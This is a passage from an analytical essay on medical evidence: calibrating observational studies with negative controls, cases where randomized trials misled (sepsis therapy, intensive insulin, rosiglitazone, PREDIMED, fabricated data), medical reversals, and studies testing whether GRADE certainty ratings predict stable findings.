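Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the simulations were unrealistic. In one of them, the negative controls had an average odds ratio of 3 and were all biased by similar amounts, while the question of interest had little bias. A sensible researcher who saw such controls would abandon the design. For a new drug, researchers could pair the same drug with other outcomes as controls, instead of using other drugs.

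They replied that using calibration to reduce false alarms means missing more real effects. They compared gut bleeding in users of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac. Without adjustment, estimates for the negative controls varied so much that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, whatever the sample size. When they matched the patients on propensity scores, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed little. The missed effects therefore result from a poor design, and leaving the p-values uncalibrated only hides the problem. Researchers who care more about missing a harm than about false alarms can use a looser threshold than 0.05, and with calibrated p-values they would know roughly how many extra false alarms to expect.

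This part of the reply is convincing, but the defence of the main assumption is weaker. Calibrating each control from the others shows that the controls resemble one another, and Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the same holds for questions outside the set. They rely on using varied controls. *Method Validity*, a chapter led by Schuemie, recommends 50 to 100 different ones, on the grounds that nobody can know the full pattern of confounding for any one question, let alone find a control that shares it. Other epidemiologists define a negative control more strictly, as one that has the same sources of bias as the question of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither assumption can be tested. It also cites a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the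 controls should share the bias of the main question.

Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated what happens when the negative controls do and don't share the bias that affects the outcome of interest. They generated datasets of 50,000 people with a known treatment effect and, in one set of runs, a confounder that the analysis left out. In those runs, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time without calibration. Calibration raised this to 91% when the confounder also affected the negative controls, to varying degrees, but to 36% when it affected only the outcome of interest. In one scenario where the bias came from a mistake in the statistical model, calibration reduced coverage of the true effect from 96% to 87%.

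A control can also fail because the drug really does affect it. Bots and colleagues cite evidence reported by Manfred Hauben and others that some "gold standard" negative controls used in drug-safety research were misclassified. In *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose a calibration method that tolerates some invalid controls. They assume that the estimates come from two bell curves, a larger one for valid controls and a smaller one for invalid ones, and calibrate using only the larger. In simulations where 10% to 30% of the controls were invalid, their method usually held false alarms at 5%, while ordinary calibration often failed to.

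A control can be an outlier for two reasons. If the drug truly causes the outcome, researchers should drop the control. If the drug has no effect but the confounding is unusually strong, they should keep it, because it shows how badly the design can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues classify controls with strong residual confounding as invalid. A method that sorts controls by their estimates alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows the drugs still has to look at the outliers.

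### What the doctor gains from measured error

The medical records gave a relative risk of 0.40 for death, with a conventional interval from about 0.37 to 0.43. The researchers could test whether physicians had tended to give the drug to fitter patients by looking at outcomes that the drug can't affect but that are more common in frail people, perhaps hip fractures and pneumonia. Suppose they find 50 such outcomes, and nearly all were less common in people who took the drug. The logs of the estimated relative risks average −0.5, which corresponds to a relative risk of 0.61, and have a standard deviation of 0.3.

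If the bias for deaths is similar, the corrected relative risk is 0.66, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.19. This correction assumes that the bias is the same whatever the true effect, which positive controls could check. The trial's interval was 0.75 to 1.28, so the two studies no longer seem to contradict each other. The records are compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm. This result is less conclusive than the uncorrected one, but it is a safer basis for a decision than an interval that leaves out the largest source of error.

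The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the researchers had used ingrowing nails and sprained ankles, which have little to do with frailty, they might have found no bias and left the 0.40 as it was. Choosing suitable outcomes requires understanding how physicians pick patients for the drug, so knowledge about design is still necessary.

Even so, with suitable negative controls, the panel can see roughly how large the study's bias is, so its GRADE rating no longer has to depend on a guess about confounding. A more sophisticated study that adjusted for hundreds of characteristics might well be more accurate than this weak design, but without negative controls it would be less safe to use, because the panel would have to assume that the adjustment had worked. The matched study of dabigatran and the cohort study of isoniazid both adjusted for a long list of characteristics, yet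 had very different amounts of error left over.

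## How randomized trials fail

Random assignment removes bias in who gets the treatment, but the rest of a trial can still go wrong. Even a properly run trial can give a misleading result by chance, and a few researchers have fabricated patients. Negative controls could expose some of these errors, but people found most of the known ones by running a better trial or checking the original data.

### Small trials that larger ones did not confirm

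Septic shock is a dangerous drop in blood pressure that follows an infection. In the late 1990s, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested a treatment called early goal-directed therapy in a Detroit emergency department. Doctors put a catheter into a large vein near the heart, then adjusted fluids, drugs and blood transfusions for six hours to bring the patient's pressure and oxygen readings to fixed targets. According to *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001), 30.5% of patients who got this treatment died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those who got standard care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international guidelines, adopted the approach in 2004.

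Also in 2001, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues reported in *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* that strict control of blood sugar saved lives in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. They used insulin to keep patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg per decilitre, while the comparison group got insulin only if theirs rose above 215. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, many professional organizations recommended the practice and hospitals adopted it quickly, although a second trial by Van den Berghe's team, in 1,200 medical patients, found no reduction in deaths.

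Larger trials in many hospitals did not confirm either result. The sepsis figures in the table come from *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015), and the NICE-SUGAR figures come from *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009).

| Treatment | Trial | Patients | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths in the comparison group | Period |
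| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed therapy | Detroit, 2001 | 263 | 44.3% | 56.9% | 60 days |
| Goal-directed therapy | ProCESS, United States | 1,341 (in three groups) | 21.0% | 18.9% | 60 days |
| Goal-directed therapy | ARISE, mainly Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 90 days |
| Goal-directed therapy | ProMISe, England | 1,251 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 90 days |
| Intensive insulin | Leuven, 2001 | 1,548 | 4.6% | 8.0% | Stay in intensive care |
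| Intensive insulin | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 6,104 | 27.5% | 24.9% | 90 days |

In NICE-SUGAR, intensive insulin caused about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Severely low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of these patients, compared with 0.5% of the other group. But even this large trial may have overstated the risk of death. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled the records of 14,171 patients from 20 trials and found a relative risk of death of 1.02 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07), compared with 1.10 in NICE-SUGAR.

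Chance is one explanation for the two early results. The Detroit trial found 16 percentage points fewer hospital deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 28. Suppose the true reduction was 5 points. A trial with 263 patients needs a difference of about 12 points to be statistically significant, so it would reach significance only about 13% of the time. Whenever it did, it would report more than twice the true benefit. Doctors hear most about the small trials that reach significance, and those are the ones that exaggerate. (The doctor's heart drug trial isn't open to this suspicion, because it reported almost no effect.)

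Stopping a trial early makes this worse. Researchers who check their results as they come in, and stop when the difference is large, are more likely to stop when chance has inflated it. *Intensive versus conventional insulin therapy*, by Arabi, Dabbagh and colleagues, mentions that the Leuven trial was stopped early after an interim analysis. The Leuven team had corrected the p-value for the repeated checks, but this correction limits false positives and does not shrink an exaggerated estimate. Their groups differed by fewer than 30 deaths.

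The other explanation is that the early trials were right about their own patients. Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues (2016), a group that includes Rivers, argue in *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* that ordinary care already included much of the treatment by the time of the later trials. In Detroit, the comparison group got 3.5 litres of fluid over the six hours. The usual-care groups in the later trials got between 4.0 and 4.4 litres, and most of their patients had received antibiotics before they joined. The Detroit patients also arrived with an oxygen reading of about 49%, far below the target of 70%. In the later trials, the average first reading was already 70% or more, so the treatment had little to correct.

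This is a serious argument, but it implies that the treatment should still help the sickest patients, or patients in hospitals that use less fluid. Rowan, Angus and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* by pooling the patient records from the three later trials. They found no benefit in patients with worse shock or in hospitals that tended to give less fluid or fewer blood-pressure drugs. Overall, 24.9% of patients died with the treatment and 25.4% without it. These trials can't show what would have happened in Detroit in 1997, but they are good evidence that the treatment adds nothing to modern care.

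Nguyen and colleagues also point to dozens of non-randomized studies that agreed with the Detroit trial. In 38 of them, with 66,862 patients, mortality fell from 40.3% to 27.6% after hospitals introduced the treatment. This is weak evidence, as their own table suggests. In Australia and New Zealand, mortality from septic shock fell from 40.3% to 22.0% between 2000 and 2012, and Gupta and colleagues note that hospitals there did not usually follow goal-directed protocols. Sepsis care was improving generally, so almost anything a hospital introduced in those years would have appeared to save lives. A reviewer who scored these observational studies against the Detroit trial in 2010 would have rated them highly reliable.

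Patients in the Leuven trial received more intravenous glucose than those in any other trial of strict glucose control, according to *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care*. If that much glucose is harmful, insulin may have protected the patients from the effects of their feeding. Researchers have since tested strict control in 9,230 patients who received no intravenous feeding for the first week, and it did not reduce deaths (10.5% died with strict control, against 10.1% without it). This result is consistent with the feeding explanation, but it is equally consistent with the benefit in the Leuven trial having been due to chance.

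If the feeding explanation is right, the Leuven trial was internally valid but not externally valid. Hospitals elsewhere made the same mistake whether or not that explanation is right.

### Outcomes and patients that hide harm

GlaxoSmithKline sold the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* summarizes a meta-analysis of 42 trials that linked the drug to 43% higher odds of a heart attack (interval 3% to 98%). The company's main evidence of safety was the RECORD trial, in which 2,220 patients received rosiglitazone in addition to their existing drug and 2,227 received a combination of two older drugs.

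*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports that 321 people in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the comparison group were hospitalized or died from cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16, which met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. But heart failure led to hospitalization or death in 61 people on rosiglitazone, compared with 29 in the other group.

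Stegenga calls the combined outcome gerrymandered, because it includes many events that the drug had nothing to do with. Including them dilutes any harm the drug does cause. Suppose that 60 of the 323 events in the comparison group were heart attacks, and that rosiglitazone caused 43% more of them, as its critics feared. The rosiglitazone group would have had 26 extra events, but the ratio for the combined outcome would have been only 1.08, and the trial could still have met its target.

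The choice of patients had a similar effect. Stegenga reports that 99% of them were white, although the trial ran in dozens of countries, and that they had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate in comparable people outside the trial. (He mistakenly says the comparison group took a placebo.) With fewer heart attacks, the trial was less likely to detect an increase. For heart attacks alone, the confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both a useful reduction in risk and an increase larger than the meta-analysis had found.

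RECORD was also open-label, or unblinded. Critics suspected that it had missed many heart attacks, because it recorded less than a third as many per year as a similar trial of a related drug. Missed events and patients who stop taking their pills usually make a difference between treatments harder to detect. This works against the researchers in most trials, but helps them in a trial designed to find no difference.

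RECORD's numbers may well be accurate, but its headline result was a poor answer to the question that patients and doctors were asking. Home and colleagues openly reported the doubling of heart failure and called the heart attack data inconclusive. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the trial's data at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration and confirmed the original findings. SPS's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* describes a later analysis of 33 trials with 21,156 patients, which again linked the drug to cardiovascular harm, especially heart failure. That analysis also found more heart attacks, but the strength of the evidence varied with the method used.

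### Broken randomization

PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of about 7,400 people at high risk of heart disease, reported in 2013 that a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil or nuts prevented about 30% of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Four years later the anaesthetist John Carlisle published a check of more than 5,000 trials and found suspicious figures in some of them, including PREDIMED.

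Carlisle's method tests whether the differences between a trial's groups at the start are consistent with random assignment. If assignment was random, any differences in age, weight or blood pressure are due to chance, and their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many p-values near 0 suggest that assignment wasn't random. Too many near 1 mean that the groups are more alike than chance would make them, which can happen when somebody invents the numbers. Researchers can't test observational studies this way because those studies don't assign people to groups at random.

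The PREDIMED researchers found several problems with the trial's randomization. When a second member of a household joined, staff had often given that person the same diet as the first. One site had assigned diets to whole clinics instead of to individuals, and another seemed to have used its randomization lists inconsistently. These problems affected 1,588 people, about a fifth of the trial.

In 2018 the researchers retracted the paper and published a corrected version. The hazard ratios hardly changed, at 0.69 for the diet with olive oil and 0.72 for the diet with nuts, and leaving out the 1,588 people made little difference. But the researchers, who had first concluded that the diet reduced cardiovascular events, now concluded only that these events were less common among people assigned to it. This caution seems right, because they could no longer rely on random assignment for a fifth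 of PREDIMED's participants. The trial's answer may still be correct, so PREDIMED would count as a trial that broke its own rules but might not count as one that gave a wrong answer.

### Invented data

Carlisle was also an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He judged that 73 of them (14%) contained false data, such as runs of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. He called 43 of the trials (8%) "zombies" because they contained so much false data that nothing in them could be trusted.

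These rates depended heavily on whether he had data for each patient. He found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only 2% of the 373 for which he had just the manuscript. The journal asked some authors for spreadsheets because it already suspected them, and later asked for one with every trial from certain countries, so 44% is probably too high an estimate for trials in general. But 2% is surely too low, because invented patients are hard to spot in a table of averages. The share of all the submissions that contained false data would be 14% if he missed nothing, and 44% if the spreadsheets he didn't see contained false data as often as the ones he did.

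The audit covered submissions to only one journal, and one person judged them. Even so, it should worry anyone who pools published trials, since a trial rejected by one journal can appear in another. GRADE's list of reasons for rating down evidence does not include fraud. A panel that follows the list will treat an invented trial as high-certainty evidence if its author described the randomization and blinding well.

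Some reviewers now screen for fabricated trials before they pool results. INSPECT-SR, a tool that Jack Wilkinson and colleagues developed, covers four areas: retractions and other published warnings, the trial's conduct and oversight, its text and figures, and its results. A reviewer might check whether the researchers registered the trial before it began, or whether one hospital could plausibly have recruited so many patients so fast. It is hard to measure how many fabricated trials the tool detects and how many honest ones it wrongly flags, because fraudsters seldom confess and nobody can be sure which of the remaining trials are genuine.

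### Trials of things that cannot work

A treatment that cannot work makes a good negative control for trials. In 2000 Leonard Leibovici, an Israeli physician, took the records of 3,393 patients hospitalized with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. He randomly divided them into two groups and had someone say a short prayer for one group. By then the patients had already recovered or died. He reported in the *BMJ* in 2001 that 28.1% of the prayed-for group had died, compared with 30.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference. But the prayed-for patients had spent less time in hospital (p = 0.01) and had shorter fevers (p = 0.04).

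By the usual standards this was a sound trial. The draw was fair, nobody could drop out, and neither the patients nor their doctors could have known who was in which group. It tested three outcomes, but the probability that at least one would reach p = 0.01 by chance is still no more than 3%. Leibovici, who did not believe that prayer works backwards in time, wanted to know whether readers would accept a correct-looking trial of something their picture of the world rules out. They shouldn't, because if none of the treatments in a field work, every positive finding is false, however well researchers design their trials.

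A 5% threshold is supposed to let through one useless treatment in 20, so one false alarm isn't a fault in the method. A method fails this test if it lets through many more. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on whether people can sense the future. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the answer at random after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the probability of eight or more would be about one in 3 billion.

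Bad luck can't explain that, and most psychologists concluded that ordinary research habits could. Researchers who decide how many people to test as they go, or who choose among several analyses after seeing the data, can produce false positives far more than 5% of the time, even if they randomize perfectly.

Scott Alexander argued in the essay *The Control Group Is Out of Control* (2014) that parapsychology is a control group for science, an idea he took from Allan Crossman. Parapsychologists use the same methods as other scientists, and Alexander thinks they often follow them more strictly because they expect hostile readers. If the effects they study don't exist, their positive results show how much false evidence those methods can produce. Alexander was responding to a meta-analysis in which Bem and colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and found an effect. He also describes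 how Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, a believer, working in the same laboratory, ran the same experiment on whether people can sense being stared at, and only Schlitz found that they could.

This control group has limits. The average effect in Bem's meta-analysis was about 0.09 standard deviations, so the research habits that produced it would not explain a treatment that halves deaths. Parapsychologists may also be unusually determined to find something, in which case their rate of false positives would be higher than that of cancer researchers. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen raised the same doubt about negative controls in observational data, which may not share the bias of the question being studied.

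Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the picture experiment with 2,115 people. Believers and sceptics agreed on the procedure and the analysis in advance, and nobody could alter the data unnoticed. Of nearly 38,000 guesses, 49.89% were right, about what chance would produce. Both experiments randomized, so randomization can't explain the different results. This suggests that the fault lay in the original experiment's weaker safeguards or its much smaller number of guesses.

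### Reversed practices and failed trials

Medical reversals, in which a trial finds an established practice to be no better than an older or simpler alternative, are not a direct measure of how often trials fail. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of them from 2003 to 2017. They found 415 reversals and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, which left 396, or 13% of all the trials.

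Many of the trials tested new treatments, so they could not count as reversals. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, 24% produced a reversal. *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal* may favour surprising results. The rate is lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, which is about 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

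None of these percentages measures how often trials fail, because in a reversal a trial usually exposed the error. Many of the practices had never passed a trial. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although hardly anyone had tested them in stroke patients. When researchers did, 10% of patients got clots with stockings and 10.5% without. Surgeons returned to doing bypass surgery on the beating heart after observational studies in the 1990s favoured it, but in a later trial of 2,203 patients, more of those who had it died within five years. Such reversals count against the evidence that doctors relied on before the trial.

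Other reversals involve a failed trial. The Leuven trial had supported intensive insulin before NICE-SUGAR contradicted its result. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not report how many of the 396 practices had started with a trial, so separating the two kinds of reversal would require checking the history of each practice.

Some of the reversals may be mistakes. One rests on a trial of nicotine patches for pregnant smokers, in which 9.4% of women quit with the patch and 7.6% with a placebo. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.96, so the patch could have nearly doubled the odds of quitting. Another reversal, of a common sleeping pill, rests on a trial with 46 people in three groups. Finding no significant benefit in a trial that small does not show that there is none. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 28%. No review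 existed for the rest.

### Do better trials excuse the bad ones?

Defenders of the usual ranking have a good reply to most of these cases. Larger trials corrected the earlier trials on sepsis and insulin, and a stricter experiment corrected Bem's. PREDIMED's faults were found because statisticians can check whether a trial's data fit what random assignment would produce. In the sepsis case, the observational studies had repeated the error and would have kept doing so as long as care continued to improve.

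Stegenga, who wants to abolish hierarchies, concedes that the existence of bad trials does not show that trials rank too high, since observational studies could all be worse. But he thinks it extremely implausible that every observational study is worse than the worst trials. The first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large observational studies, and many trials are poor. He cites a review of 107 trials of one treatment, in which it was unclear in 85% whether the researchers had concealed the assignments, and another of 127 trials, in which the researchers reported how they had randomized in only 15%. Faulty trials therefore refute the claim that any trial beats any observational study, but not the looser claim that trials are typically better.

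This defence works only if somebody pays for a second trial. Correction took eight years for insulin and about 13 for sepsis, and in the meantime doctors treated patients based on the first trials. A flawed trial that nobody repeats is never corrected, so it never appears in a list of failures. The defence can also become circular, as scoring observational studies against trials can. If experts always side with trials over other kinds of evidence, only another trial can show that a trial was wrong.

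### What a failure rate would need

A list of failed trials can't show how often trials fail, because it leaves out the total number of trials. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 trials, others repeat 100 of them on a larger scale, and 40 of the repeats contradict the original results. The failure rate among the repeated trials is 40%. Among all 1,000 it could be as low as 4%, if every trial that nobody repeated was right, or as high as 94%, if every one was wrong. People tend to repeat trials whose results are influential or surprising, or that they doubt, and these probably fail more often than the average trial.

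The cleanest solution would be to draw trials at random from a public register, including those whose results were never published, and repeat each with many more patients of the same kind and the same comparison treatment. If the comparison treatment changed, a different result would be hard to interpret, as in the dispute over sepsis, where nobody can tell whether the first trial was wrong or the results differed because care had changed.

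The reviewers would then need to measure each kind of failure separately. They would record how far each original estimate was from the new one, how many of the original benefits disappeared, and how many real benefits and harms the original trials had missed. RECORD shows why they should count harms separately. Auditing the patient-level data for every trial in the sample, not only the suspicious ones, would give a rate of fabrication.

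Repeating hundreds of trials would be very expensive. A cheaper start would be to take the practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues examined, pick out those that doctors adopted because of an earlier trial, and count how many held up in the later trial and how many did not. That count would still cover only practices that somebody thought worth retesting, in trials published in famous journals.

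Ranking trials against observational studies requires knowing how often each is wrong about the same questions. A 30% error rate would be a poor record for trials, but it would still justify ranking them first if the observational studies were wrong 45% of the time.

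## Whether evidence grades predict which findings last

Researchers can also test GRADE's ratings without knowing the true effects, by checking whether later studies change the estimates. If highly rated estimates are usually close to the truth, as the rating implies, new studies should seldom change them and should change poorly rated ones more often.

### The 2015 test

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) ran the first test of this kind in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They collected 50 bodies of evidence rated high in 37 Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight randomized trials. They put the trials in date order and pooled only the earliest ones (for example, the first four, then the first six). This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, each resembling what a reviewer would have had at some earlier date. They treated the estimate from the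 full body as the correct answer.

Thirteen professional reviewers from seven centres in Austria, Canada and the United States then graded the partial bodies of evidence. Two reviewers independently graded each body without seeing the final result, and settled any disagreement by discussion or with a senior colleague's help. An estimate counted as stable if it kept its statistical significance and stayed similar in size to the final estimate. The team tried three thresholds for how similar the sizes had to be.

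The researchers also used an earlier survey to learn what people take the grades to predict. It had asked 208 people who write or use systematic reviews how likely estimates at each grade were to hold up as new studies appeared.

| Grade | Partial bodies with this grade | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 17 (11%) | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition |
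| Moderate | 68 (42%) | 61% to 85% | About as many as expected |
| Low | 51 (32%) | 34% to 60% | More than expected |
| Insufficient (very low) | 24 (15%) | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

Estimates with high grades therefore held up less often than users expected, and those with low grades more often. Gartlehner and colleagues used the C-index to measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The C-index compares every estimate that lasted with every estimate that changed, and gives the share of pairs in which the lasting one had the better grade, counting ties as half. Random grades would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The scores were 0.56 to 0.58, with confidence intervals running from about 0.5 to 0.67.

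If the findings in each grade had lasted as often as the survey led people to expect (taking the middle of each range), the C-index would have been about 0.75. A C-index of 1 was never realistic, because four grades produce many ties.

The graders disagreed, which was part of the problem. Their agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, and six of the 13 had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer. In an earlier test, reported in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two reviewers graded 51 outcomes from one review. They agreed well on whether studies were consistent (0.84, where 0 is chance) but hardly at all on whether the results were precise (0.18).

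The shortfall in the high grades is less certain than it looks. On the strictest definition, 12 of the 17 estimates lasted, and a result that poor would still occur about 8% of the time if the true rate were 86%. There is stronger evidence that "insufficient" estimates lasted more often than expected. If their true rate were 33%, 13 or more of the 24 would have lasted only about 3% of the time. Both calculations treat the partial bodies as independent, although each full body supplied about three of them. The clearest lesson is that the graders were too pessimistic about weak evidence. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, but still consider GRADE a suitable way to convey uncertainty.

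### What the test could not detect

An estimate of a treatment's effect can stay the same as more studies are added and still be wrong, because the studies may all have the same flaw, as the observational studies of sepsis care did.

The choice of evidence also favoured low-graded evidence. Every body in the sample ended up rated high, so the sample left out treatments whose later trials contradicted promising early ones, which are the cases where a low grade would have been a good warning. High-graded evidence was favoured too, because the final estimate included the early trials, and a partial body containing most of the trials could hardly differ much from the whole.

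The graders also used a variant of GRADE written for US government reviews. It defines grades partly by how likely findings are to remain stable, so the test is fair for the variant but perhaps less fair for GRADE in general.

The test's most important limitation for ranking methods is that all the evidence came from randomized trials. It therefore examined only the deductions GRADE makes after assigning a starting grade, not whether GRADE is right to start trials at high and observational studies at low.

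### Later tests

Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues followed up in *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common* by asking why high grades fail. They randomly selected 100 Cochrane reviews, each with a yes-or-no outcome rated high, and found that 38 had too little data to keep the risk of a chance error within the usual limits. When they regraded those 38, they found that 74% should not have been rated high under the existing guidance. Many of the failures may therefore come from people misapplying GRADE. This also casts some doubt on the 2015 test, which accepted Cochrane's high ratings as correct without checking them.

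Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their updates. The odds that a grade would change were 2.1 times higher for low and very low grades than for moderate and high ones. But the estimates moved by similar amounts whether the grade had risen or fallen, and the average change was close to zero in both cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues see this as a challenge to current methods of appraisal. The near-zero average is weak evidence for that, because a low grade does not imply that the estimate is too favourable, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. The similar size of the movements is stronger evidence, though only 16 grades had fallen from the top two levels to the bottom two.

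The most favourable result for GRADE is in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), which covers 150 updated Cochrane reviews. The effect kept its direction and statistical significance after the update in 27 of the 29 reviews rated high (93%), compared with 76% of those rated moderate, 65% of those rated low and 75% of those rated very low. The typical high-rated estimate moved by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the other grades.

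On these figures, a high grade helps predict whether a finding will last, but distinguishing among the other three grades adds little. The C-index calculated from the same numbers is about 0.60, hardly better than in 2015, because fewer than a fifth of the reviews were rated high. Counting the kinds of problem in a body of evidence gave a steadier pattern, with effects keeping their direction and significance in 93% of reviews with no problems, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

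Some of the advantage of high grades comes from arithmetic, because adding two trials to a pool of 20 moves the average less than adding two to a pool of three, whatever the trials' quality. Judging by how much the standard errors shrank, updates added about a third more information to the typical high-rated review and between 35% and 64% more to the typical review in the other grades. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole advantage.

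### A different definition of certainty

GRADE's developers could answer these tests with a point they present only as a clarification. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), including Gartlehner, say in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* that a grade expresses confidence that the true effect lies in some range or on one side of a threshold, not confidence in the estimate itself.

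Panels with different thresholds can give the same data different grades, as with the corticosteroid trials for pneumonia, so a grade can't be expected to predict how far the estimate will move. Suppose a panel is highly certain that a treatment prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000, and new trials then lower the estimate from 30 deaths prevented to 15. The panel was right, since 15 is still above 10, but a test of whether estimates keep their size could count this as a failure.

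This is a reasonable defence of panels that state their thresholds. It shows that the old tests measured the wrong thing, but not that GRADE's ratings are reliable. To find that out, someone would have to check how often later evidence fell on the side of the threshold that the panel had chosen. The working group kept the new definition in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025), but some reviewers still use the old one. *The impact of maximal fat oxidation intensity exercise*, a 2026 review, states that high certainty means further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. The tests of stability are the relevant ones for readers who interpret grades that way.

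### Do concealment and blinding change results?

A GRADE rating combines different kinds of problems. A small trial can be wrong in either direction, whereas a trial in which doctors could foresee patients' treatment assignments should tend to overstate the treatment's benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that combining such problems in one rating hides their separate effects. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly in meta-epidemiological studies, which compare many trials to learn how their methods affect their results.

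In the best-known early study, published in 1995, Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared trials with and without proper allocation concealment. They used 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth, and made the comparison within each meta-analysis so that both kinds of trial had tested similar treatments. Jelena Savović and colleagues did the same in 2012 with 1,973 trials from many fields. In MetaBLIND, published in 2020, Helene Moustgaard and colleagues analyzed 1,153 trials and looked separately at who had been blinded. Each ratio below is the odds ratio in trials without the safeguard divided by the odds ratio in trials with it, so a ratio under 1 means that the weaker trials made treatments look better.

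| Study | Missing safeguard | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schulz, 1995 | Allocation concealment (inadequate) | 0.59 |
| Schulz, 1995 | Double-blinding | 0.83 |
| Savović, 2012 | Allocation concealment (inadequate or unclear) | 0.93 |
| Savović, 2012 | Double-blinding (absent or unclear) | 0.87 |
| MetaBLIND, 2020 | Blinding of patients who reported their own outcomes | 0.91 (0.61–1.34) |
| MetaBLIND, 2020 | Blinding of assessors who judged subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

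If well-concealed trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, Schulz's figure implies that badly concealed ones would give 0.47, making a modest benefit look dramatic, while Savović's implies 0.74. One reason for the difference may be that Savović and colleagues combined inadequate concealment with unclear concealment. Some researchers conceal assignments properly without reporting it, so the "unclear" group includes well-concealed trials and looks less biased. Savović and colleagues also found that the bias came mostly from subjective outcomes, with little sign of it when the outcome was death.

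MetaBLIND found no average effect of blinding. But its interval for symptoms that patients report themselves includes an exaggeration of 39% in unblinded trials, so it can't show that blinding is unnecessary. Meta-epidemiological studies are also observational. Nobody assigned these trials at random to be blinded or not, so the unblinded ones may also differ in size, funding or the care their researchers took.

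Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided most of this problem in 2012 by finding 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Most of these trials had highly subjective outcomes, so 36% is a possible effect of not blinding assessors, but not necessarily the typical one.

Newer results haven't settled the matter. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the evidence as inconsistent. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* compares 224 dentistry trials and reports that effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were properly blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examines side effects in 82 trials. The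 odds ratio for harm was about a third lower when patients were not blinded (a ratio of 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88), so the drugs looked safer than in blinded trials.

The features that GRADE rewards seem to matter, but less than Schulz's study suggested, and how much they matter varies widely by outcome. A panel has good reason to deduct for missing blinding when the outcome is pain, but hardly any when the outcome is death, as with the doctor's heart drug.

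### Rules of thumb and the burden of proof

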